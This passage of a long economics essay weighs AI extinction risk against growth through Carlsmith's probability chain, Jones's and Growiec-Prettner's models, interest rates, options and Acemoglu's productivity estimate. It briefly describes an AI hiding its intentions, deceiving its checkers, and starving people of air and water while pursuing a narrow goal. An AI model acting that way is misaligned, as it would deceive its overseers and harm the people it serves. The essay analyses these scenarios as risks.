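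One commenter noticed that nobody in the model produces anything, so the AI loses nothing when people die. An AI that valued what people make might do better by trading with them.

### A chain of six probabilities

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* takes a different route. It presents an interactive model that follows a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The user enters six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. The first is the chance that people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a human level or above. Later ones cover whether people will deploy systems that seek power in unintended ways, and whether anyone will manage to stop them. The model multiplies the six numbers:

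P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Small changes in the inputs have large effects. Raising the answer to every question from 60 percent to 80 percent raises the chance of catastrophe from 4.7 percent to 26 percent. The median result among the AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report was 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to their answers implies that a tenth of experts would get a result above 17 percent and a twentieth would get one above 27 percent. A few reviewers rejected the way Carlsmith split up the question.

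Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that such chains look less alarming once each input is a range instead of a single number. Suppose each of the six probabilities is equally likely to be 30 or 90 percent, independently of the others. The average result is still 4.7 percent, but the median is only about 2 percent, because a few low probabilities make the whole product small. The danger is slight in most possible worlds and very high in a few. This matters to someone who could find out which world he lives in, but someone who has to decide beforehand still faces an average risk of 4.7 percent.

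The interactive model shows its assumptions, as Cowen wanted. But an economist would hesitate to call it a model of a process, because it doesn't represent anyone's choices. Competition between laboratories, for example, is only a percentage that the user types in. *A Model-based Approach* cites a dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on a plan. The comparison is limited because there are no past AI takeovers to study, whereas biologists can count the fish around an oil platform.

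### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones took the danger as given and worked out how much of it people should accept in return for faster growth, a question that suits economics better. He presented an early version at Markus Academy (2023), an online seminar at Princeton, on May 26, eleven days after Cowen's interview. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), followed in November, and an economics journal published it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

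In his simpler model, each further year of AI use raises consumption by a rate g and kills everyone with probability δ. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The gain from another year is g and the expected loss is δ × v, so people should go on until

v = g / δ

American agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 per remaining year for a 40-year-old. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the gain is 10 and the loss is 6, so people should proceed. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 and they should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

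In the first case, how long they should go on depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. As people grow richer they have more to lose, so v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, v reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. If utility flattens faster, at a rate that economists consider at least as realistic, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

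A simplified example makes the difference easier to see. Let death count as 0 and a year of life today as 6, and let c be consumption relative to today's. Two possible utility functions are

u = 6 + ln c

u = 7 − 1/c

Both functions give a utility of 6 at today's consumption and the same value for the next dollar. With the first, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, while with the second, utility never reaches 7. If AI will either kill everyone or multiply consumption by 10, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of survival times the new utility, u, exceeds 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/u. The first function gives a new utility of 8.3 and an acceptable risk of about 28 percent, and the second gives 6.9 and about 13 percent.

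| Consumption rises | Acceptable risk, u = 6 + ln c | Acceptable risk, u = 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| 1-million-fold | 70% | 14% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 14.3% |

With the first function, people should accept almost any risk if the gain in wealth is large enough, a result Jones finds unappealing. With the second, no amount of wealth justifies a risk above one in seven. Jones prefers functions with a ceiling, as do most economists in this literature. But economists use decisions about ordinary wages and savings to estimate how fast utility flattens, and nobody has observed a person choosing between incomes a hundred times and a million times today's.

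Jones's fuller model has lower thresholds because he assumes incomes would grow 2 percent a year even without AI. With his other assumptions, this halves the one-in-seven ceiling to 7.1 percent. For AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year, the acceptable one-off risk is 4.9 percent.

Longer lives change the answer far more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, the 4.9 percent would rise to 29 percent. Extra consumption adds less and less as utility nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year.

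Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, caring more about later generations lowers the acceptable risk, in the limit to zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the same concern can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too. Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* that the distant future should count nearly as much as the present, so his philosophy would lead him to one of these extremes, depending on whether AI lowers the death rate.

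### Waiting, and paying for safety

Jones's basic comparison is between using AI and doing without it, though he notes that it may be better to wait until the technology is safer. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had already studied that option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (July 2023). Jones summarizes their result as showing that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large costs and benefits if the costs are partly irreversible.

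An invented example shows why. A technology has a 90 percent chance of yielding benefits of 10 a year for 20 years and a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and a year of small trials would reveal whether it is harmful. If the harm is permanent and amounts to a loss of 500, immediate adoption is worth 130 on average (90 percent of 200, minus 10 percent of 500). Waiting for the trials is worth 171 (90 percent of 190). If people could undo the harm by withdrawing the technology, with a total loss of 50, immediate adoption would be worth 175, more than waiting. Extinction is irreversible, so the case for delaying a technology that might cause it depends on whether people would learn anything useful in the meantime.

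*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original had missed it.

In a second paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will build the technology anyway and asked what safety is worth. If s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

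s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Jones first uses values he considers low. He assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, that the risk is 1 percent, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 1.8 percent. The full model gives 15.8 percent of GDP in the baseline case and an average above 8 percent across many random combinations of assumptions. All these estimates count only people alive today. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the Covid pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

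The weakest input is the assumed effectiveness of the spending. The baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. No data support these fractions, and some people who work on AI safety think that others in the field have made matters worse. The result depends just as much on the size of the risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, optimal spending is zero once the risk falls below about 0.24 percent, so a skeptic who puts it at 0.1 percent can accept the mathematics and still oppose any spending.

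### A tolerable risk of 0.28 percent

Two European economists have built the most detailed of these models. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reduce the chance of catastrophe to four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI comes to outperform people at every economically valuable task, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ is the chance that goals that began well later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

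If all four are 50 percent, the result is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner call this scenario "Radically Agnostic". Cowen would not accept it as a description of his own view, and with some reason, since answering 50 percent to all six questions in the chain based on Carlsmith's report gives only 1.6 percent.

The paper also comes closer than Jones's to describing how the world would end. In one scenario, people need two kinds of goods but have taught the AI to value only the first. Producing the second kind, such as fresh water or breathable air, uses resources and adds nothing the AI values. The AI therefore cuts that production to the minimum, though it bears people no ill will. In another scenario, the AI ignores dangerous side effects of growth, and the hazard rate (the yearly probability of extinction, given survival so far) rises with consumption.

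Growiec and Prettner's main result is far stricter than anything in Jones. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, assuming AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate and what they consider realistic risk aversion. This limit is very sensitive to risk aversion, and rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility.

The result depends almost as much on where utility is set to zero, an assumption the paper does not vary. Jones chose the zero point so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, in line with the values that American agencies use. Growiec and Prettner put it at subsistence, and the numbers in their tables fit a present consumption level about 47,000 times subsistence. Utility today is then so close to its maximum that growth can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption.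 If they had used Jones's figure of 6 and kept their other assumptions, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore weak support for stopping AI, though an acceptable risk of 16 percent would not justify ignoring the danger.

They estimate that, with logarithmic utility, society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. But the economy in their model grows by 30 percent a year, so within seven years the remaining eighth would exceed everything people consume today.

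### What the models can settle

These models turn an estimate of the danger into a decision. Alexander's 33 percent is above every threshold in Jones's baseline case, as long as utility has a ceiling, so he should want to stop even an AI that would make everyone infinitely rich and double their lifespans. Hubinger's 10 percent is too high if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if it halves the death rate. Caplan, who scoffs at the danger, should go ahead in either case. The equations give none of the three a reason to change his estimate, because the models take the danger as an assumption.

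The models raise a problem for anyone who expects little growth from AI but still favors developing it, as Cowen does. He expects AI to add about half a percentage point to yearly growth, which would make people about 5 percent richer after ten years. In the simplified example, the acceptable extinction risk is then only 0.8 percent under both utility functions, and no more than 4 percent even after fifty years. Someone who expects so little extra growth has little reason to accept much risk, unless he counts on large gains in health or thinks that AI of this kind could not kill everyone. Acemoglu can make the second argument, since he doubts that the technology is powerful. It is harder for Cowen to make, because he thinks AI is already extraordinarily capable and that slow human institutions hold growth down.

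### Was the demand fair?

Cowen was right to ask for explicit assumptions. In an essay, nobody would have noticed that a year of life was valued at 400 years of consumption, or been able to find the programming error in the study of pauses.

His comparison with Covid was less fair. Epidemiologists had case counts to test their models against within weeks, and climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records, but there is no such record for human extinction. Even epidemic models describe the spread of a virus much better than they describe politics or public behavior. Officials who plan for war also have no equation for the probability that one government will attack another. They rely on war games and expert judgment, and still treat the danger as real.

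One commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* rejected the demand, arguing that any mathematical model would be "pretense of knowledge" given radical uncertainty about where AI is going. Cowen should find this argument familiar from Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge", which criticized economists for imitating the exactness of physics. Like Cowen, the commenter wanted people to explore the technology and stay alert to its risks, but thought that formal models would make the discussion worse.

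Cowen's reaction to another of Jones's models suggests that he would be hard to satisfy. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why he did not accept Jones's account of economic growth, in which population is the main input, Cowen called it "far too much a one-factor model" and not very predictive. Economists have long historical records of growth, but a model of human extinction would have to do better than Jones's without any such record.

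Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty makes his standard even harder to meet. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology, then any model that claims to give the probability of extinction must be wrong, and if some model could give it, his agnosticism would be mistaken. He can both demand a model and remain agnostic only if the demand is a rule about the burden of proof, under which people who want to restrict AI must show their evidence first. That is a coherent political position, but it means the absence of a model is not evidence either way, since on his view a good one would be missing whether AI was safe or deadly. The rule should also apply to his own optimistic forecast, for which he offered no model.

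A narrower version of the demand would avoid this problem. The simulation the reader sent to Cowen depends on how well AI systems can deceive the people who check them and how well those people can detect the deception. Researchers can measure both on existing systems and see whether the gap is growing or shrinking, without forecasting where the technology will lead.

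## Market prices as evidence against doom

Cowen also judges warnings about AI by how people invest. He argues that if investors expected a catastrophe, market prices would reflect it, and that if worried people believed their own forecasts, they would invest accordingly. He therefore asks them why they are not "short the market", meaning invested to gain when prices fall.

### Cowen's challenge

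In January 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) presented an essay by three economists Cowen admired, who claimed that interest rates showed no sign of powerful AI, safe or unsafe. In October 2024, Cowen used the idea to challenge effective altruists in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). He wrote that they master subjects from animal welfare to asteroids, but that he had never met one who understood finance comparably well. He listed ten replies he often heard, including that nobody knows when the world will end and that money is useless once it has, and rejected them all, leaving readers to work out why. He added that market prices "basically offer zero support" for the predictions of doom.

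His preferred investment is a put, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a share index stands at 100, the right to sell it at 60 is cheap because few people expect the index to fall that far. If it drops to 40, that right is worth 20. If there is no crash, the buyer loses what the put cost. In August 2026, Marginal Revolution suggested that worriers spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts, keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments, and think of any loss as money spent on a mistaken insurance policy.

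Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw some risk that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought that betting on falling prices would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble, when the owner of a put option could sell it at a profit. He thought people reveal their beliefs about AI through their short positions rather than by owning AI shares, because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on the shares.

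At a conference, some people worried about AI told Tyler Cowen that the end of humanity would come as a surprise, because a superintelligent machine would hide its intentions. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he replied that they were predicting that their own ideas would fail to persuade. If market prices never fall in advance, then neither new evidence nor further argument will have convinced the investors whose trades set those prices.

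### What an efficient market would know

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect what investors know. If traders learn that frost has destroyed next year's coffee crop, they buy coffee at once, and the price rises long before shops run short. Anyone who knows something others have missed can profit by trading on it, and that trading moves the price.

In *AGI and the EMH*, the essay Cowen had presented, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this idea to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes human life as much as farming or industry did. They argued that either such AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, as low long-term interest rates suggest, or the market is badly wrong. If the market is wrong, people who recognize the error can bet on rising rates, or borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. They estimated that such an error would create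 a trillion dollars of potential profit in the US Treasury market alone.

Cowen says his argument requires only that prices will fall at some point after people recognize that doom may be coming, not that a strong version of the hypothesis holds. But his appeal to markets conflicts with his own agnosticism, because if nobody can foresee where AI will lead, bond traders can't either.

### Share prices

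Expected abundance raises the value of companies and expected extinction lowers it, so the two effects may cancel out. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the working paper that grew out of the essay, gives three further reasons to distrust share prices as a test. The company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on a stock exchange. It may not keep its profits, because it has promised to give them away or a government seizes them. Faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 due in twenty years is worth $55 now at an interest rate of 3 percent, but only $15 at 10 percent.

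In October 2026, Shapira answered Cowen with a valuation of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. He claimed that a believer in doom who added up the companies' future profits, allowing for the chance of extinction, would pay about 20 times next year's expected profits, which was roughly the index's actual price.

Suppose, for example, that one investor wants a return of 8 percent and expects their profits to grow 3 percent a year. They will pay 1 / (0.08 − 0.03), or 20 times next year's payment. Another investor wants the same return but sees a 7 percent yearly chance of extinction and expects profits to grow 10 percent a year. They will pay 1 / (0.08 + 0.07 − 0.10), which is also 20 times next year's payment. The two agree on the price, although the first expects business to continue indefinitely and the second expects humanity to last about fourteen years.

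Comparing the share prices of different kinds of company doesn't show whether investors expect AI to be dangerous. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if AGI were coming, companies it could replace should be cheap and companies that own it should be expensive, but a safe AI boom would produce the same pattern.

Shapira was less confident about bonds. He headed the next part of the conversation "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

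### Real interest rates

Real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, are a better test because abundance and doom should both raise them. The usual formula, with the danger written as a separate term, is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer.

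Expecting doom raises interest rates. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 2 percent gets back $102. If there is a 1 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, he will want about $103 to make the loan equally attractive. People who expect to die also have less reason to save, so fewer of them offer loans. Expecting abundance raises rates too, through γg. If people expect to be several times richer in 2040, an extra dollar means less to them then than it does now, so they save less and borrow more, and rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

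If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, consumption growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. Consumption growth of 30 percent would give a real rate of 31 percent, which no advanced economy has come near.

To test the link between growth and interest rates, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and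 colleagues calculated that the American ten-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 predicted growth of 2.6 percent a year, though they said this took their results "far too seriously".

The link is loose, however. Changes in expected growth explain no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates in any of the paper's regressions. The November 2023 draft also has no results from a planned test using patents, which would help separate cause from correlation.

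The evidence on δ comes mostly from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal illness, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory that people invest less when they expect shorter lives. For whole countries, the paper cites studies of how saving related to the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War, but some of the correlations it reports are positive and others are negative.

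The formula may also exaggerate the effect of abundance. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could remain valuable to them however rich they become, and they would have no reason to save less. Interest rates would then stay low during the boom, though Chow and colleagues note that expected extinction would still raise them.

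Uncertainty can even reverse the effect of growth on interest rates, because people who fear they will be among the losers save more. The economist Caleb Maresca has found effects in both directions. His *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI will redirect workers' income to people who control AI systems, and that each household's share will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition for wealth. In a later model, which Marginal Revolution excerpted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls nearly to zero.

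### How large the effect of doom would be

A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is a hazard of about 1.05 percent a year, so it adds about one percentage point to r. More generally, if the chance of extinction is p and the danger is spread evenly over T years, then

δ = −ln(1 − p) / T

AI safety researchers differ widely on p and T. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, puts the chance at around 10 percent within a decade. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it above 50 percent. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* gives estimates by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and by David Krueger, who runs the AI safety group Evitable.

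| Chance of extinction | Close to the forecast of | Percentage points added to r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent within 10 years | | 0.1 |
| 10 percent within 10 years | Hinton | 1.05 |
| 50 percent within 10 years | Soares | 6.9 |
| 99.9 percent within 100 years | Yampolskiy | 6.9 |
| 50 percent within 5 years | Krueger | 13.9 |

Yampolskiy sounds far more pessimistic than Soares, but his forecast implies the same yearly danger.

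These effects would appear in full only if the typical investor shared the forecast. Even then, the one-point effect of Hinton's forecast would be hard to see. The American ten-year real rate rose about 2.6 points during 2022, from roughly −1 percent to 1.6 percent, mainly because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. Chow and colleagues left out of their main regressions any case where a country's real rate changed by more than 3 points between surveys, because such cases were too noisy.

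The level of rates doesn't settle the matter either. Britain's ten-year real rate was −0.2 percent at the end of 2022. The formula cannot produce a negative rate when people are impatient and expect growth, so something outside it must have pulled the rate down. Aging populations, cautious savers and central banks are possible causes. If such forces can lower the rate by more than a percentage point, they can also hide a one-point increase caused by fear of extinction.

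A jump of 7 or 14 points would be obvious, and there is no sign of one. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Shapira conceded this point to Cowen in October.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields usually fell, whereas rising fear of extinction should push them up. The fall might mean that investors thought doom or extreme abundance had become less likely, or merely that they expected slower growth.

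### Why worried people buy AI shares

Yglesias replied to Cowen that worriers believe AI will become enormously more capable and that this might kill everyone. The second belief drives their politics, but the first matters more to an investor. Some prominent worriers he knows recommend buying many out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off only if share prices rise a lot. For an investor, he wrote, the opposite of their position is that AI is a bubble. He found it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

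The calls partly meet Cowen's standard, since they expire worthless if there is no boom. But buying them is a bet that AI will be powerful, which Cowen doesn't doubt, rather than a bet that it will be dangerous.

Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, also invests according to his forecast. He sees a 15 percent chance of catastrophe over the next several decades, and he saves more than he used to because AI might leave him unable to earn a living. According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, he owns shares in the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix and in two companies that rent out computing power, and he keeps about half his investments in broad index funds. If AI disappoints, he will lose money on the shares but have many years of wages to make up the loss.

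Soares, in contrast, has put nothing into his retirement account for a decade. He behaves as the interest-rate formula predicts, and Gleave does the opposite. If some investors act like Soares and others like Gleave, growing alarm about AI could leave interest rates unchanged.

### Why prices might miss the danger

Markets correct mistakes because people who spot them can profit, but that works badly for extinction. A trader who knew for certain that everyone would die in 2030 could make money in 2028 only if other traders had begun to believe it too. A fund manager who bet on doom would lose clients each year it didn't happen and collect nothing if it did. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* adds that a bet needs an agreed way to settle it, and that a short seller is exposed to price changes in the meantime.

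The effect on interest rates also depends on how many people expect doom. If people who share Soares's forecast hold 1 percent of the world's invested wealth and everyone else ignores the danger, they might raise the interest rate by about 0.07 percentage points.

Earlier shocks support both sides. The S&P 500 set a record on February 19, 2020, almost four weeks after China sealed off Wuhan, and then lost a third of its value in less than five weeks. Investors had been slow to react to public information about a new virus. But someone who took the news seriously in January could have bought cheap puts and sold them in March, as Cowen recommends.

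The Cuban Missile Crisis is a closer parallel, though even a nuclear war might not have killed everyone. Chow and colleagues cite a study of American, Canadian and Mexican share prices which concluded that investors saw very little risk that either side would use nuclear weapons. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen said that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Perhaps investors judged the crisis better than he did. They may also have realized that selling shares wouldn't help them in a nuclear war.

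Cowen's argument that prices must fall as the warnings spread also looks weaker than it did in 2024. By autumn 2026 the warnings had reached company heads and most American voters, yet the S&P 500 still sold for about 20 times expected profits. Professional investors may have remained unconvinced. But investors also learned how powerful AI had become from the same news that frightened voters.

Whether puts are a good buy depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that ordinary crashes pay back 70 cents of every dollar spent on puts, so a person who spends $5,000 a year loses $1,500 on average, and that half of all AI catastrophes would give enough warning for the puts to pay off. With a 10 percent chance of extinction in ten years, the puts would have to return 57 times their cost in a crash before an AI catastrophe for the buyer to break even. With a 50 percent chance, they would have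 to return about nine times their cost. Hinton could reasonably turn down Cowen's advice on these numbers, but Soares would need a different reason to do so.

### Borrowing before the end

People who expect extinction couldn't collect winnings after it happened, but they can still gain by borrowing, because a borrower gets the money first. In Bet On It's *AGI Doom AMA*, Caplan joked that believers in doom should be "maxing out every credit card", since they might as well live well before they die. His bet with Greg Colburn works like a loan. Colburn already has Caplan's money and repays double only if the world survives, which amounts to a real interest rate of roughly 20 percent a year.

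Suppose someone borrows $100,000 for ten years at a real interest rate of 4 percent, with nothing to pay until the end. He will owe $148,000 if humanity survives. If he puts the chance of extinction by then at 50 percent, his expected repayment is $74,000. At 10 percent, it is $133,000, so he gains only if he has a very good use for the money now. Borrowing on a credit card at 20 percent interest is a bad deal even for someone as pessimistic as Soares.

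Few people can get such a loan. Banks want monthly payments and collateral, and they don't lend to young researchers against future wages. Homeowners with large mortgages, rich investors and governments can borrow for decades at low rates. Philanthropic foundations have an even easier option, which is to spend their endowments sooner. People with savings can do the same on a smaller scale, as Soares has done by not adding to his pension.

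Even someone who firmly expects doom may not want to be left with a large debt if it doesn't come. Yampolskiy saves as much as he can for retirement because, he explains, he would rather not be poor if humanity survives. This is more reasonable than it may seem given his 99.9 percent estimate of doom, because if the danger is spread evenly over the century, humanity has a 25 percent chance of lasting another twenty years. Someone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe also has reason to spend borrowed money on that work instead of on living well, and philanthropists who did so would put upward pressure on interest rates too.

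### Which probabilities prices can rule out

Market prices are good evidence that investors as a group don't put the probability of extinction within a decade near 50 percent, and equally good evidence that they don't expect growth of 30 percent a year soon. Even if γ is only about a half, as the estimates by Chow and colleagues suggest, such growth would add some 15 percentage points to the interest rate. Anyone whose forecast is as extreme as that of Soares or Krueger therefore has to claim to know something investors don't. They should also be able to explain why they aren't borrowing, or at least saving less.

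A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is too small to detect in bond prices. The same chance spread over thirty years would add only about a third of a percentage point to real interest rates. Cowen's own forecast of half a point of extra growth would add about a quarter of a point, so bond prices can't confirm that forecast either.

A risk much smaller than 50 percent is enough to matter for policy. Jones's limit of 4.9 percent for AI that brings 10 percent growth would raise the real interest rate by only half a percentage point if the risk were spread over ten years.

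## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's economic effect and his doubts about AGI

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated AI's economic effect directly rather than inferring it from market prices. He derived his ceiling of 0.66 percent from estimates of how much work AI could profitably take over within ten years and how much money that would save.

Other forecasts were far higher. Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise world output by 7 percent, and the consultancy McKinsey thought AI and other automation could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to yearly growth in rich countries. In the baseline scenario of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output doubles within a decade.

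### An economy made of tasks

In Acemoglu's model, the economy combines many tasks into one final product. Workers or capital, including software, can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. For example, a hospital visit combines booking, scanning, diagnosis and billing, and the hospital switches to software for billing once it costs less than a clerk.

AI can raise output in this model in four ways:

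- It can take over tasks from workers.
- It can make workers better at tasks they keep, as when a program writes routine code and the programmer spends more time on design.
- It can improve the machines that already do a task, such as automated IT security.
- It can create tasks that did not exist before.

Acemoglu counts only the first two.

To get from savings on single tasks to a figure for the whole economy, he uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

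TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that the affected tasks make up × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 14 percent cheaper. The same bookkeeping now costs $4.30, which frees 70 cents for other things, so output rises by about 0.7 percent. Firms will also rearrange their work, but for a small improvement this adds almost nothing, because in a competitive economy they were already using their workers and machines about as well as they could. The approximation gets less accurate as the changes get larger.

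### The four inputs

Acemoglu based his estimate of how much work AI could do on research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 tasks from a database of American occupations. He kept only the tasks in which AI could handle more than half of the activities. These "exposed" tasks make up 20 percent of American work, measured by wages.

Automating much of that work may cost more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23 percent of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years, but they studied only computer vision, the software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied their figure to all AI and admitted that this was "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent, which he rounds to "5 percent" in interviews. The figure refers to work, though headline writers often change it to 5 percent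 of jobs.

He took the savings from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to office professionals, who finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved queries 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent, and Acemoglu treated time saved as labor cost saved. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the affected industries, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The whole calculation is

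0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The arithmetic is correct, except that the paper gives the yearly gain as 0.064 percent, while a tenth of the 0.66 percent total is 0.066. The first draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) excerpted that April, gave a total of 0.71 percent.

The inputs matter much more than these slips. Acemoglu tested two changes himself, and the last two rows of the table extend his method further:

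| Assumption | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Add an experiment on programmers, who worked 56 percent faster | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| 30 percent of exposed work is profitable to automate | 6% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| All exposed work is profitable to automate | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All exposed work is profitable, and AI halves its cost | 20% | 50% | 10% |

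The 23 percent is the weakest input, because the profitable share could be much higher for language models than for computer vision. To inspect its products with software, a factory has to install cameras and train the software on its own images. A language model needs less preparation, because the same model can summarize one customer's contracts and answer another's email.

By this method, AI would have to cut costs by 14.4 percent in about 35 percent of the economy, or by 25 percent in all of the exposed work, to reach Cowen's forecast of about 5 percent over ten years. Either is a much bigger change than Acemoglu expects, but neither requires AGI.

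### Hard tasks, and the step to GDP

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. He calls a task easy if success is simple to observe and depends on the action in a simple way, as with boiling an egg or checking the identity of someone locked out of a computer system. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because many causes can interact and no large record of correct diagnoses exists for an AI system to learn from. The system mostly has to copy doctors, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as an average doctor.

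His research assistant sorted verbs and work activities into easy and hard ones by hand, and an algorithm then classified all 4,089 exposed tasks. About 73 percent came out easy, measured by wages. Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed that AI would cut their labor costs by 7 percent, half the figure for customer service. That makes an overall saving of 3.7 percent, and the calculation becomes

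(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53 percent

The rounded inputs shown here give 0.52 percent, and the unrounded ones give 0.53.

GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper production encourages investment. If capital grows in proportion to output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income, which is 43 percent. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent then becomes a GDP gain of 1.16 percent, and 0.53 percent becomes 0.93 percent, though the paper's introduction gives the lower GDP figure as 0.90. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the GDP gain is 1.4 to 1.56 percent. The 1.5 percent that Acemoglu now quotes is therefore close to the top of his published range. He warns that this larger figure overstates the benefit to consumers, because they give up some consumption to pay for the extra investment.

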